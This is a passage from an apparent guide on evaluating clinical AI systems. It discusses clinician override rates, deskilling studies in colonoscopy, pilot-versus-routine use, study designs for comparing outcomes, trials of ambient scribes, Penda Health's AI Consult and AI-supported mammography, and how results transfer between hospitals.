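Override rates are easy to misread, because dismissing a false alert is the right thing to do. Imagine two hospitals that each receive 100 alerts, of which 20 are correct, and whose nurses override 75:

| | False alerts overridden | Correct alerts overridden | Correct alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 73 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 18 |
| Hospital B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 5 |

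Nurses in hospitals A and B both override 75% of alerts. Those in hospital A are using the alerts well, but those in hospital B do no better than if they chose at random. A report that gives only the override rate would hide this difference.

### Colonoscopy without AI after AI arrives

Using an AI system may also change how clinicians work without it. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The share in which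 the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

The study was observational and other things changed at the same time, so it does not prove *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine, though many people took it as proof. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 counting those done with AI (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The doctors may have found less because they were busier. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its national screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. That could have changed the mix of patients as well as the workload.

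The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. But two other results in the paper make deskilling a less convincing explanation. First, detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. If doctors had only come to depend on the AI, they should have done at least as well with it on as they did before it was introduced. Second, most of the fall occurred among five female endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 male endoscopists, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The women's larger drop may also be partly chance, because an unusually high rate in one period tends to be lower in the next, whatever happens in between.

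Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and they seem unlikely to have lost their skill in three months. They may have paid less attention on days without AI because they had got used to its help. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest a loss of motivation and focus.

A Norwegian trial tested whether any effect lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

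| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that less experienced endoscopists improved while they had AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. This is compatible with the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is gone. Their trial was too small to exclude a modest lasting loss, and three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

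The two studies leave open whether AI weakens doctors' skills, but a hospital can test its own clinicians without the system before the pilot and again some months later. If they have become worse, patients are at greater risk during an outage than they were before the hospital started using the system.

The Polish result also affects how to read trials that switch AI on and off in the same clinic. After the AI was introduced, detection was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it. Comparing only those two rates would suggest a benefit, but both were lower than the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced.

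### Eye screening in Thailand

Clinicians sometimes cannot use a system as its designers intended, even when they want to. The classic example is a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It had done about as well as specialists on stored images. In 2020, Google researchers led by Emma Beede described what happened when nurses used it at 11 clinics in Thailand.

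In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no properly darkened room for taking the photographs. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see an eye specialist at another hospital, even if the nurse thought the photograph looked fine. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because the journey could mean missing a day's work. Where the internet was slow, an upload could take more than a minute while patients queued. When the connection at one clinic failed for two hours, staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

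An AUROC would not have shown any of these problems, so a team that looked only at accuracy would not have known what to fix. The researchers changed the rules so that a specialist reviewed rejected images before anyone asked the patient to travel. In 2022, a Thai-led team reported a larger study of the system with 7,651 patients at nine sites. It detected 91% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for specialists who read the same images, and specificity was about 95% for both. Google later licensed the technology to partners in Thailand and India. The early failures were therefore reasons to repair the process. The 2022 study did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

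### Why behaviour in a pilot may not last

Clinicians who volunteer for a pilot and receive extra training may not behave like their colleagues. Pilot users also tend to have someone to call when the system goes wrong. They know that researchers are watching, which can make them more careful (the Hawthorne effect), and they pay more attention to the tool while it is new.

A language-model assistant at Saint-Luc university hospital in Brussels shows how different a pilot and ordinary use can be. As *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports, the assistant answers questions about a patient's record and drafts notes. Twenty-eight senior physicians tried it for a month, and the hospital then offered it to all its physicians, nurses and students:

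| | One-month pilot | Five months of general use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Regular use | 64% used it daily | 55% used it at least weekly |
| Answers that users rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
| Conversations about diagnosis or clinical decisions | 25% | 11% |

The researchers think the feedback rate was higher in the pilot because of selection bias and a Hawthorne effect. The later drop matters because ratings were a main way to learn about errors. During general use, users sent about 20,000 messages and rated 190 answers. If 1% of the answers had contained a serious error, that would have been about 200 answers, and the hospital would have received ratings for only about two of them if users had rated them no more often than other answers. Users would probably report obvious errors more often than that.

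For most of the month, the pilot tested a limited version of the assistant that could search only the hospital's own clinical documents. The team switched on the complete system in the last week, so most users were new to searching medical literature and records from other hospitals with it when general use began.

The study supports the claim that a hospital can run such an assistant and that many staff will keep using it, but it provides little evidence about safety. The researchers chose not to collect patient outcomes, and they learned about errors mostly from the ratings. Users reported one invented statement and a few omissions during the pilot, but nobody checked a random sample of answers against the records. Continued use isn't evidence of accuracy, because people can grow attached to a tool whose mistakes they don't see.

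Clinicians can become better or worse at using the system after a pilot. Some learn what it does badly and get better at rejecting those outputs. In Brussels, the radiotherapy doctors worked out useful prompts and shared them. Other users check less as the system becomes familiar, or ignore it because it once wasted their time. A ten-week pilot is seldom long enough to show which of these changes will prevail.

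### What a pilot should log

The most useful record sorts the cases in which clinician and system disagreed by who was right and what the clinician then did. For the example of 1,000 cases at the start of this section, it would look like this:

| | Clinician followed the system | Clinician rejected the system |
|---|---|---|
| System right, clinician wrong at first | 54 errors corrected | 36 chances missed |
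| System wrong, clinician right at first | 12 new errors | 28 errors caught |

The agreement rate that DECIDE-AI recommends reporting would not separate the 54 from the 12. To do that, the team needs the right answers for a random sample of cases and each clinician's opinion from before the output appeared. Asking for that opinion takes time, and physicians defer less once they have committed themselves, so the logged cases may look better than ordinary use. For low-risk systems, the team can instead hide the output in a random share of cases, as Cusacovich and colleagues did, and see how often clinicians make the same mistake without it.

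The log should record who the user was, because an average can hide differences between clinicians. If 20 clinicians accept 30% of harmful outputs between them, all of them may sometimes be careless, or six may accept everything while the other 14 check properly. The hospital would need to improve the screen in the first case and talk to the six clinicians in the second. A pilot of 1,000 cases is too small to tell these apart, because each clinician would see only about two harmful outputs. Simulated cases with planted errors can supply more.

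The pilot should also record which outputs nobody opened, how long users took to respond, whether they looked at the source, and what they did next, such as ordering a test. These records need dates as well as totals, because clinicians' behavior can change over time. Suppose that a year after the pilot, clinicians accept 80% of useful corrections instead of 60%, and 70% of harmful ones instead of 30%. Total errors would fall from 58 to 56, so a hospital that tracked only the total would see a slight improvement. But errors made by following the system would rise from 12 to 28, so more than twice as many patients could be harmed by wrong outputs, some of which their clinicians would once have rejected.

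## Testing whether patients do better with the system than without it

A hospital can know how accurate a system is and how its clinicians respond to it without knowing whether patients are better off. To find out, it has to compare patients treated with the system to similar patients treated without it. Many pilots use patients from the quarter before the pilot for the comparison, because the hospital already has their data.

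### Why before-and-after results mislead

Suppose the death rate on a ward falls from 3% in the three months before a sepsis alert goes live to 2.5% in the three months after. The alert may have saved lives, but other explanations are at least as likely.

Hospitals that buy an AI system often retrain staff or rewrite protocols at the same time, and either change could help patients. Patients also differ by season. If the alert went live in March, the earlier period was winter, when more frail patients arrive with flu and pneumonia. Comparing the same months of two years removes the seasonal difference but leaves more time for other things to change.

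*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an unusually high or low figure to be followed by one closer to the average. Suppose 20 wards each average ten emergency calls a month. In a given month, about one of them will record 16 or more by chance alone. If managers pick that ward for the pilot because it seems to need the most help, its next count will probably be close to ten, and the system will appear to have cut emergency calls by more than a third.

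A new system can also change what staff record. Suppose doctors diagnose sepsis in 100 patients before the pilot, and 20 of them die. During the pilot, they diagnose it in 100 similar patients, and 20 die again. But the alerts also prompt them to diagnose sepsis in 50 milder cases that they would previously have recorded as simple infections, and one of these patients dies. Mortality among patients with recorded sepsis falls from 20% to 14%, although the system has changed nobody's outcome.

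A comparison group treated over the same months removes most of these problems if the two groups were alike at the start. It does not solve the recording problem if only the staff who have the system change what they write down.

### Ways to build a fair comparison

The easiest improvement on a simple before-and-after comparison is an *interrupted time series*. Analysts plot monthly results for a long period before and after the system goes live and test whether the level or slope changes at that point. If mortality has been falling by 0.05 percentage points a month for years, the average for the year after will be 0.6 points lower than for the year before, even if the system has no effect. A time series shows this existing trend, but it cannot separate the system's effect from that of anything else that began in the same month.

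In a *staggered rollout*, the hospital gives the system to a few wards at a time. If the hospital randomizes the order, the study is a stepped-wedge trial. In most months, some wards have the system and others don't yet, so analysts can compare them within the same month. They need to do this because patients with the system come mostly from the later months, and any general improvement over time would otherwise look like an effect of the system.

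Researchers can also randomise patients, clinicians or whole wards to have the system or not. Randomising patients needs the smallest sample, and it works well when the software acts before a clinician is involved, for example by sorting X-rays. It works badly when clinicians learn from the system's advice, because they will use what they learned on patients in the other group.

| Design | What it controls | What can still mislead | Main cost |
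|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | Existing trends, and seasons if the data cover enough years | Other changes in the same month; altered recording | Years of consistent data |
| Staggered rollout in random order | Trends and hospital-wide changes | Few groups; later groups may get a newer version | The last wards wait; the analysis is harder |
| Randomising patients | Nearly all differences between the groups | Clinicians apply what they learned to both groups | Software that can switch on and off for each patient |
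| Randomising clinicians | Most differences, if there are enough clinicians | Colleagues share advice; groups may work at different sites | More patients, because one clinician's patients resemble each other |
| Randomising wards or hospitals | Sharing between colleagues | Chance differences between a handful of wards | The most patients and sites |

### Note-taking tools in pilots and in trials

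Some studies of software that drafts the clinical note from a recording of the visit have had a control group, and others have not. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians at six US health systems before they started using a tool called Abridge and again 30 days later. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025) reported similarly favourable results from 46 participants in Pennsylvania.

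The drop in burnout is hard to interpret. The clinicians in the six health systems were volunteers, and people may be most likely to volunteer for such a tool when they are unusually worn out. Only 272 of the 451 participants completed both surveys. If those who dropped out gained nothing, the average improvement would be about 8 percentage points instead of 13. The second survey's questions also began with "With Abridge", which could lead clinicians to credit the tool.

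*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual practice for two months. Physicians given Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that chance could explain. Scores for burnout and workload generally improved with both tools. Physicians also said that the AI-drafted notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

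A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, tested Abridge itself. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a staggered rollout to 66 clinicians, who were randomly assigned to one of three waves. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, exhaustion fell and clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation. Professional fulfilment, one of the two main outcomes, did not rise significantly. Clinicians also seemed to work less after hours, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysts excluded the most extreme 3% of observations.

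The trials therefore confirm the pilots' finding that these tools can make documentation less tiring, but the time saved is modest and depends on the product. As in the pilots, clinicians knew whether they had the tool and rated their own exhaustion, a weakness that randomisation could not remove. The main outcomes of both trials concerned clinicians, so neither trial shows that patients did better.

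### Penda Health's first study

Two studies of a language model in Kenya looked more closely at how patients fared. Both took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients have infections or other common complaints, and clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision, provide most of the care. The results may not carry over to a hospital with sicker patients and senior doctors on hand.

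Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can ignore its advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's introduction as a quality improvement project between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Clinicians with and without it handled nearly 40,000 visits in total. A panel of 108 physicians then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

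From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and about 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and about 49% with it.

The tool was assigned at random, so this is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But the panel judged care from the notes, and the tool also made the notes longer. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. When the panel counted missing history as an error, the clinician may sometimes have taken the history but not written it down.

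The 13% reduction also reflects Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. In February, when Penda was still fixing the software and had not begun coaching clinicians, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could be chance. From March, managers coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked on leaving red alerts unresolved. A clinic that installs the tool without this effort may see less benefit. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the panel, so independent confirmation would be useful.

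Patients' own reports were weaker evidence that the system helped. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients in a trial whose main outcome was treatment failure. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Family physicians, who also did not know, decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

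Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08). In absolute terms, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

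The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned. Some in the control group may also have used AI Consult until four days before the trial, which would have made the groups more alike.

The physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and neutral or worse in the other 82. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those 716 included all 195 cases of full compliance and all 82 cases of doubtful advice, at least 439 would remain in which a clinician had no good reason for not fully following sound advice. Incomplete compliance probably removed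 much of the tool's potential benefit.

This review covered only red alerts. It provides no information about patients with a dangerous condition for whom the tool showed a green light.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The odds of treatment failure were slightly higher with the tool in the raw counts (odds ratio 1.08) but lower after adjustment (0.77). News reports differ in which result they give. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, which are higher with the tool.

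The likeliest explanation is that the two groups saw their patients at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, clinicians with the tool treated 1,088 of the trial's patients and those without it treated 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
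| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

At each clinic, the tool reduces failures by a quarter. But the overall failure rate is higher with the tool, because most patients in the tool group attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic.

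Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal or report failures by clinic, so this explanation is an inference. It is plausible because seven clinics treated 65% of the AI group's patients but only 27% of the control group's. If failures were about two and a half times as common at those seven clinics as at the others, that alone would explain the gap between 1.08 and 0.77. With an average of only six or seven clinicians per clinic, this imbalance can easily arise by chance. The earlier study largely avoided it by dividing each clinic's clinicians between the two groups.

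The adjusted figure is the better estimate. The adjusted results favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's result towards the average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A benefit that appears only after adjustment still deserves less confidence than one that also appears in the raw counts.

### Whether the trial shows that the tool was safe

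The trial recorded 14 serious adverse events with the tool and 17 without it, too few to support the abstract's claim that the assistance "was safe". The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so if the trial's patients were typical, that range would correspond to anything from about 1,000 fewer hospitalisations and deaths a year to about 1,400 more.

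The claim therefore depends on the reviewers' judgement of individual cases, and they could easily overlook harm that occurred because a clinician, reassured by a green light, did not look further. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation or referral on arrival, for whom a mistake could have been most dangerous. A more defensible conclusion is that reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool among about 4,700 patients.

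Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a definitive trial would need more than 100,000 patients, and the usual sample-size formula supports this. By that formula, a trial would need about 144,000 patients to detect a true odds ratio of 0.77 for hospitalisation or death, or 216,000 after allowing for patients who share a clinician. At the pace of the 2025 trial, enrolling even 144,000 patients would take about three and a half years.

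NPR quotes a similar figure, 139,000, from co-author Bilal Mateen, but in connection with treatment failures. Treatment failures are more common, so a trial could detect the same odds ratio for them with about 40,000 patients. Such a trial would be expensive but feasible for a large network.

### Better notes and better-off patients

In the trial, as in the earlier study, physicians who read the notes preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. These ratings are surrogate outcomes. They matter to patients only if better plans on paper lead to better care and that care improves their outcomes.

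*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these steps directly. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria were asked to write a plan for each patient and revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The health workers found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients.

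Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model's feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The health workers did not detect significantly more disease. They followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the useful ones.

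This means that a hospital shouldn't treat ratings of notes as proof of better care. It doesn't prove that Penda's improvement was limited to the notes, since the health workers, the patients and the instructions to the model were all different. The physicians' ratings in Nigeria were surrogates too, because the model's advice never affected anyone's treatment.

Even an improvement in care may have little effect on how patients do, because many primary care conditions get better on their own. Suppose a tool prevents treatment errors in 7 of every 100 visits, but only 1 in 50 of those errors would have made the treatment fail. The tool would then prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits, far too few for the Kenyan trial to detect.

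Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. In the first Penda study, 7.9% of patients who were given inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the treatment they wanted. A tool that stopped clinicians from prescribing needless antibiotics could therefore appear to make care worse.

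### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial came closer to measuring what matters to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two.

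The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 82 with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval was an 18% increase, so the system narrowly passed.

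The result supports the claim that this use of AI does not increase interval cancers by more than a fifth. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% difference as a reduction due to AI, but chance could explain it, so the result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and sensitivity was 81% rather than 74%, with no loss of specificity. But the group screened with AI had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The number of interval cancers is therefore a better outcome measure than the number of cancers found at screening, though it is still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer.

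The benefit to the health service is clearer. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that the AI system cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If a hospital mainly wants to save staff time, evidence that patients do about as well with the system as without it may be enough to justify using it.

### Does every tool need a trial?

Majid Afshar, who led the Wisconsin trial, compares AI tools to drugs. In UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, he argues that trials are needed to prove that a new tool works as intended. Without them, hospitals may spend money and clinicians' attention on products that make no difference. A product is also hard to remove once staff depend on it.

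The case against requiring a trial every time is that trials are slow and expensive, while software changes quickly. The Swedish trial, which tested version 1.7 of a system called Transpara, enrolled its first patients in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version is probably at least as good, but a better score on one measure doesn't guarantee that patients will benefit.

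GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the Kenyan trial was published. A newer model would probably give better advice, but clinicians would not necessarily follow it. The trial's findings on how clinicians used the tool may therefore stay relevant for longer than its estimate of the benefit.

Waiting for more evidence before using the tool could also harm patients. If the best estimate from Kenya is right, a year without it would mean about 2,000 additional treatment failures across Penda's clinics. The model costs about four cents per patient, or $16,000 a year for 400,000 visits, not counting software and staff. Penda could reasonably keep using AI Consult while it collects more evidence. This argument would be much weaker for an expensive system, or for one that could easily cause serious harm.

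Trials can also provide weak evidence. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published up to late 2023. The main result was favourable in 81% of them, but 63% took place at a single centre and half had 359 patients or fewer. Just over half mainly measured diagnostic performance. Han and colleagues suspect that unfavourable trials often go unpublished.

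They also point out that randomisation may not be the best way to measure an image reader's accuracy. In a *paired* study, radiologists and the AI system read the same images, so differences between patients cannot affect the comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one in which a radiologist and an AI system together found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. A paired study is an inexpensive way to measure accuracy, but it cannot show which way of reading leaves patients better off, because each patient receives only one course of care.

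The sensible approach is to match the evidence to the harm a tool could do and to what its maker claims for it:

| Tool | Reasonable evidence before wide use |
|---|---|
| Fills gaps in a clinic's appointment book | An interrupted time series of missed and wasted appointments |
| Drafts notes that a doctor checks | A staggered rollout in random order, with a check of errors in a sample of notes |
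| Marks suspicious areas on scans that a radiologist still reads | A paired study, then monitoring of missed cases |
| Replaces one of two human readers, or guides urgent treatment | A randomised trial with outcomes that matter to patients |

A vendor that claims its appointment software saves lives would still need to show that it saves lives, however harmless the software is.

Randomisation also need not be slow or costly. Few hospitals can train every ward in the same week, so most introduce a system in stages anyway. If they choose the order at random instead of starting with the keenest wards, and collect the same data from the wards that are waiting, they get a fair comparison for little more than the cost of the rollout. The Wisconsin team did this with 66 clinicians, and *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes its methods for other hospitals to use. A hospital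 has to decide on the order before the first ward goes live, because it can no longer randomise once every ward has the system.

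## Whether the result holds at another hospital, after an update or a year later

Most hospitals will never run their own trial, so they rely on results from elsewhere, often for an older version of the software. Those results apply only to the extent that the conditions of the original trial match those at the hospital relying on them.

### What must stay similar

| Condition | What can go wrong if it differs |
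|---|---|
| Patients | Age, severity and how common the condition is affect both accuracy and the number of false alerts |
| Equipment | An image reader may respond to the make of the scanner |
| Record-keeping | A blank field may mean "no" at one hospital and "nobody asked" at another |
| Treatment | An alert adds little where staff already treat patients early |
| Staffing | An alert is useless if nobody is free to answer it |
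| Threshold | The same score can flag many more patients |
| Software version | A new version can make different mistakes |

Differences between one hospital's patients and another's are the easiest to anticipate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and in 10% elsewhere. Every model in the study was worse at ranking patients by risk outside the specialist centres.

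The effect of equipment is harder to see. In another of their examples, a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on details such as the scanner model and the priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. The model had apparently relied on how the hospitals handled their patients, which could be quite different at another hospital.

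Record-keeping can vary even between colleagues. Among 40 clinicians who examined women with ovarian tumours, the share of patients they recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from none to about 20%. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

Even if a system is equally accurate at two hospitals, it will benefit fewer patients at the one where staff already notice more of the deteriorating patients in time. Suppose that at each hospital, 100 of every 1,000 patients would deteriorate and the system flags 80 of them. At the first hospital, staff would have noticed 30 of the 80 in time anyway. At the second, which has an experienced rapid response team, they would have noticed 65. The alerts can bring earlier treatment to 50 patients at the first hospital and 15 at the second. If earlier treatment prevents deterioration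 in half of these patients, the system prevents 25 cases at the first hospital and seven or eight at the second.

### Which stages a second hospital can skip

A second hospital can decide what to repeat in four steps:

1. Get the first hospital's full results, including the software version, the threshold, the excluded patients and any technical failures.
2. Mark each of the seven conditions as similar, different or unknown, and treat unknown as different.
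3. For each difference, repeat the stage of testing that would reveal its effect.
4. Set the required results in advance. If the system falls short, do not rely on the first hospital's later stages either.

A model card, a short standard description of an AI system, helps with the comparison. According to the California Attorney General's Office (2026), it covers the intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and outside testing. The office opposes a proposed federal rule that would stop requiring model cards for certified health software. Even if the rule takes effect, a hospital can ask for a model card in its contract.

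| Stage | When to skip or shorten it | When to repeat it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Check on past records | Shorten it if many similar hospitals had consistent results | Patients, equipment or record-keeping differ |
| Silent trial | Shorten it to a few weeks if the version and data feeds are the same | The system needs new connections or local training |
| Approval | Reuse the documents, but make the decisions again | The use, the users or the law differ |
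| Live pilot | Shorten it if staffing, screens and supervision are similar | Different staff will act on the output |
| Comparative trial | Skip it if a sound trial tested this version and usual care is similar | Usual care differs greatly, or the system will replace a human check |
| Monitoring | Never | Always |

Suppose a second hospital wants the record summariser from the earlier example. It would run the same version on similar wards, but it records allergies in a separate pharmacy database and relies on junior doctors at night. It should check a sample of summaries of past records, run the system silently for two weeks to test the pharmacy connection, and hold a short live pilot that includes the night doctors, but it doesn't need to repeat the full ten weeks.

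### Whether a model can ever be validated for good

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. A validation study describes how a model performed in one setting during one period, so calling a model "validated" without naming the setting and period means very little.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, is a clear example of change over time. Researchers applied it to 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Its AUROC did not decline steadily, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate. In the last year, a unit where 5%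 of patients died would have looked better than predicted, though its death rate was nearly twice the average.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, recommend that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards. The hospital would start with past records, then run the model silently and adjust it to local data. The researchers argue that many models depend on how a hospital works as well as on biology. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

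A small hospital may not have enough patients, staff or money to test the software itself. With 40 cases of a condition a year, it would need more than six years to collect the 250 needed for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity, and the software would have changed by then. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the US government, reports that small hospitals lack the resources even to train staff to use AI. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems use AI but under half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

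Evidence from many sites can fill part of this gap by showing how much results vary. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% *prediction interval*, the range in which the result at a new site would probably fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89. When the ranges are this wide, the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform on one hospital's patients. If they were narrow, a small local check might be enough.

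The word "replaced" in the title of the paper by Youssef and colleagues therefore seems too strong. Studies at other hospitals can rule out a bad product before anyone connects it, and they include rare cases that one hospital would seldom see. But even results from 50 hospitals could not have revealed the wrong file format in Toronto. It makes sense for large studies to estimate accuracy and for each hospital to check that nothing has gone badly wrong locally. Even 30 local cases can reveal a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 30%.

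### What happened to shared testing

Small hospitals could also share the cost of testing. In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to test AI systems for US hospitals, and later spoke of about 30 labs. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the plan collapsed in early 2025. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, now calls the plan a mistake and says hospitals were more interested in monitoring the tools they already had. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

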